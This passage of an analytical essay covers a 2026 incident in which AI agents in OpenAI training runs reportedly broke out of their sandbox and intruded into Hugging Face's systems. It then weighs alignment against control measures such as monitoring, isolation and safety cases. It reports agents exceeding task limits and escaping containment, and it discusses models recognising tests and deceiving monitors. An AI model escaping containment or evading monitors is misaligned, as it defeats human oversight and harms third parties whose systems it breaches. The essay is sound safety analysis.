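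Security practitioners have mostly attributed the breach to a company's neglect of basic precautions. An essay on AI as Normal Technology, a site by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, takes a position between the two views but closer to the practitioners'. It argues that known methods of AI control, meaning restrictions from outside the model, would have prevented the breach, and that extra money would probably do more good in control than in alignment. It adds that control is not a solved problem, because more capable agents will need better restrictions.

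Each reading identifies a false premise. One premise was that the agents would respect the limits of their task, and the other was that they could not exceed them. If either had been true, the breach would not have happened, because it required both agents that would try to get out and an environment that let them out. The disagreement is about which premise a developer can make true sooner. On that question the case for control is strong, because engineers can test a network boundary directly, whereas a model that behaves well in tests may have recognised that it was being tested.

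Alignment and control are not independent barriers, because a persistent agent that ignores its instructions is also the one most likely to find a hole in the sandbox. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026).

The essay describes it as somewhat reassuring that rogue behaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, as Narayanan and Kapoor's general view of AI would predict. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because agents that are good at hiding their behaviour would not appear in the record. The essay also acknowledges that its earlier analysis paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and assumed too readily that companies would take basic precautions.

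### What OpenAI revised

OpenAI first responded by restricting operation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, announces a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the company's latest models intended for deployment. It also discloses that OpenAI had not previously monitored all training and test runs that used tools. The company made monitoring compulsory for all such runs with models above a certain capability, which takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the runs themselves. Staff who receive the most serious alerts have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false and should otherwise pause the run, which rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

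OpenAI also strengthened the isolation, adding controls intended to keep agents off the internet even if one part of the system was compromised. On 20 September, a network configuration mistake still gave a model in training limited access. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, states that the resulting halt in training and testing of the most capable models lasted 11 days. The claim of isolation had now failed after two rounds of repairs, each time through a new gap. This pattern is expected when engineers remove causes one at a time and new ones keep appearing, and it is a reason to stop basing the safety case on that claim.

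On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express quotes its description of safety cases as "an aspirational north star we are building towards", and it adds that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment, but they recommend tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further work, and keeping records of agents' activity that nobody can alter. These measures address two assumptions behind an ordinary failure count, that the tests are representative and that the record is complete.

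The phrase expresses an aspiration, which can't be refuted, so the guidelines are a plan and not yet a safety case. That is more honest than announcing a safety case without the evidence for one. Mowshowitz praised the plan but doubted that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, even if OpenAI carried out all of it. He would also count a blocked attempt as an incident. This seems right for the same reason that NASA should have counted eroded seals as incidents. A blocked escape shows that the premise about the agent's behaviour is false, even though the premise about the sandbox held that time.

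Earlier in September, OpenAI had introduced a framework for disclosing misalignment incidents and reported six that it had not made public before. Disclosure helps outsiders find broken premises, but they can't calculate a failure rate from six incidents without knowing how many runs those incidents came from. A company that looks harder for incidents will also report more of them, even if its models have improved.

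Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November OpenAI required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In July, however, the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for more than a week before OpenAI made the connection, so stopping jobs quickly helps only if monitoring also detects problems quickly and misses few of them.

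The clearest change to the argument came on 18 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the Hugging Face incident showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and adds monitoring, alignment and further controls as separate layers. In the terms used for the shutdown system, OpenAI narrowed the conditions of operation and replaced one universal premise with several lines of support. Those lines give less support than their number suggests if they share a weakness, and a model that can deceive its monitors while looking for a way to escape could defeat several at once.

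OpenAI also has its strongest models continuously attack its own containment. This provides direct evidence about the premise that failed, which is much better than assuming it, but the evidence covers only the models that do the attacking. A stronger model in training may find weaknesses they missed, so containing today's models does not show that the next one will be contained.

On 30 November, OpenAI extended the idea to the whole industry. It proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with their ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). To help set common thresholds, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity could indicate when a model has become capable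 enough to need a new safety argument, but not whether the monitors work. To show that they work, developers would have to agree in advance how much misbehaviour a monitor may miss, and test it on misbehaviour that its designers have not seen.
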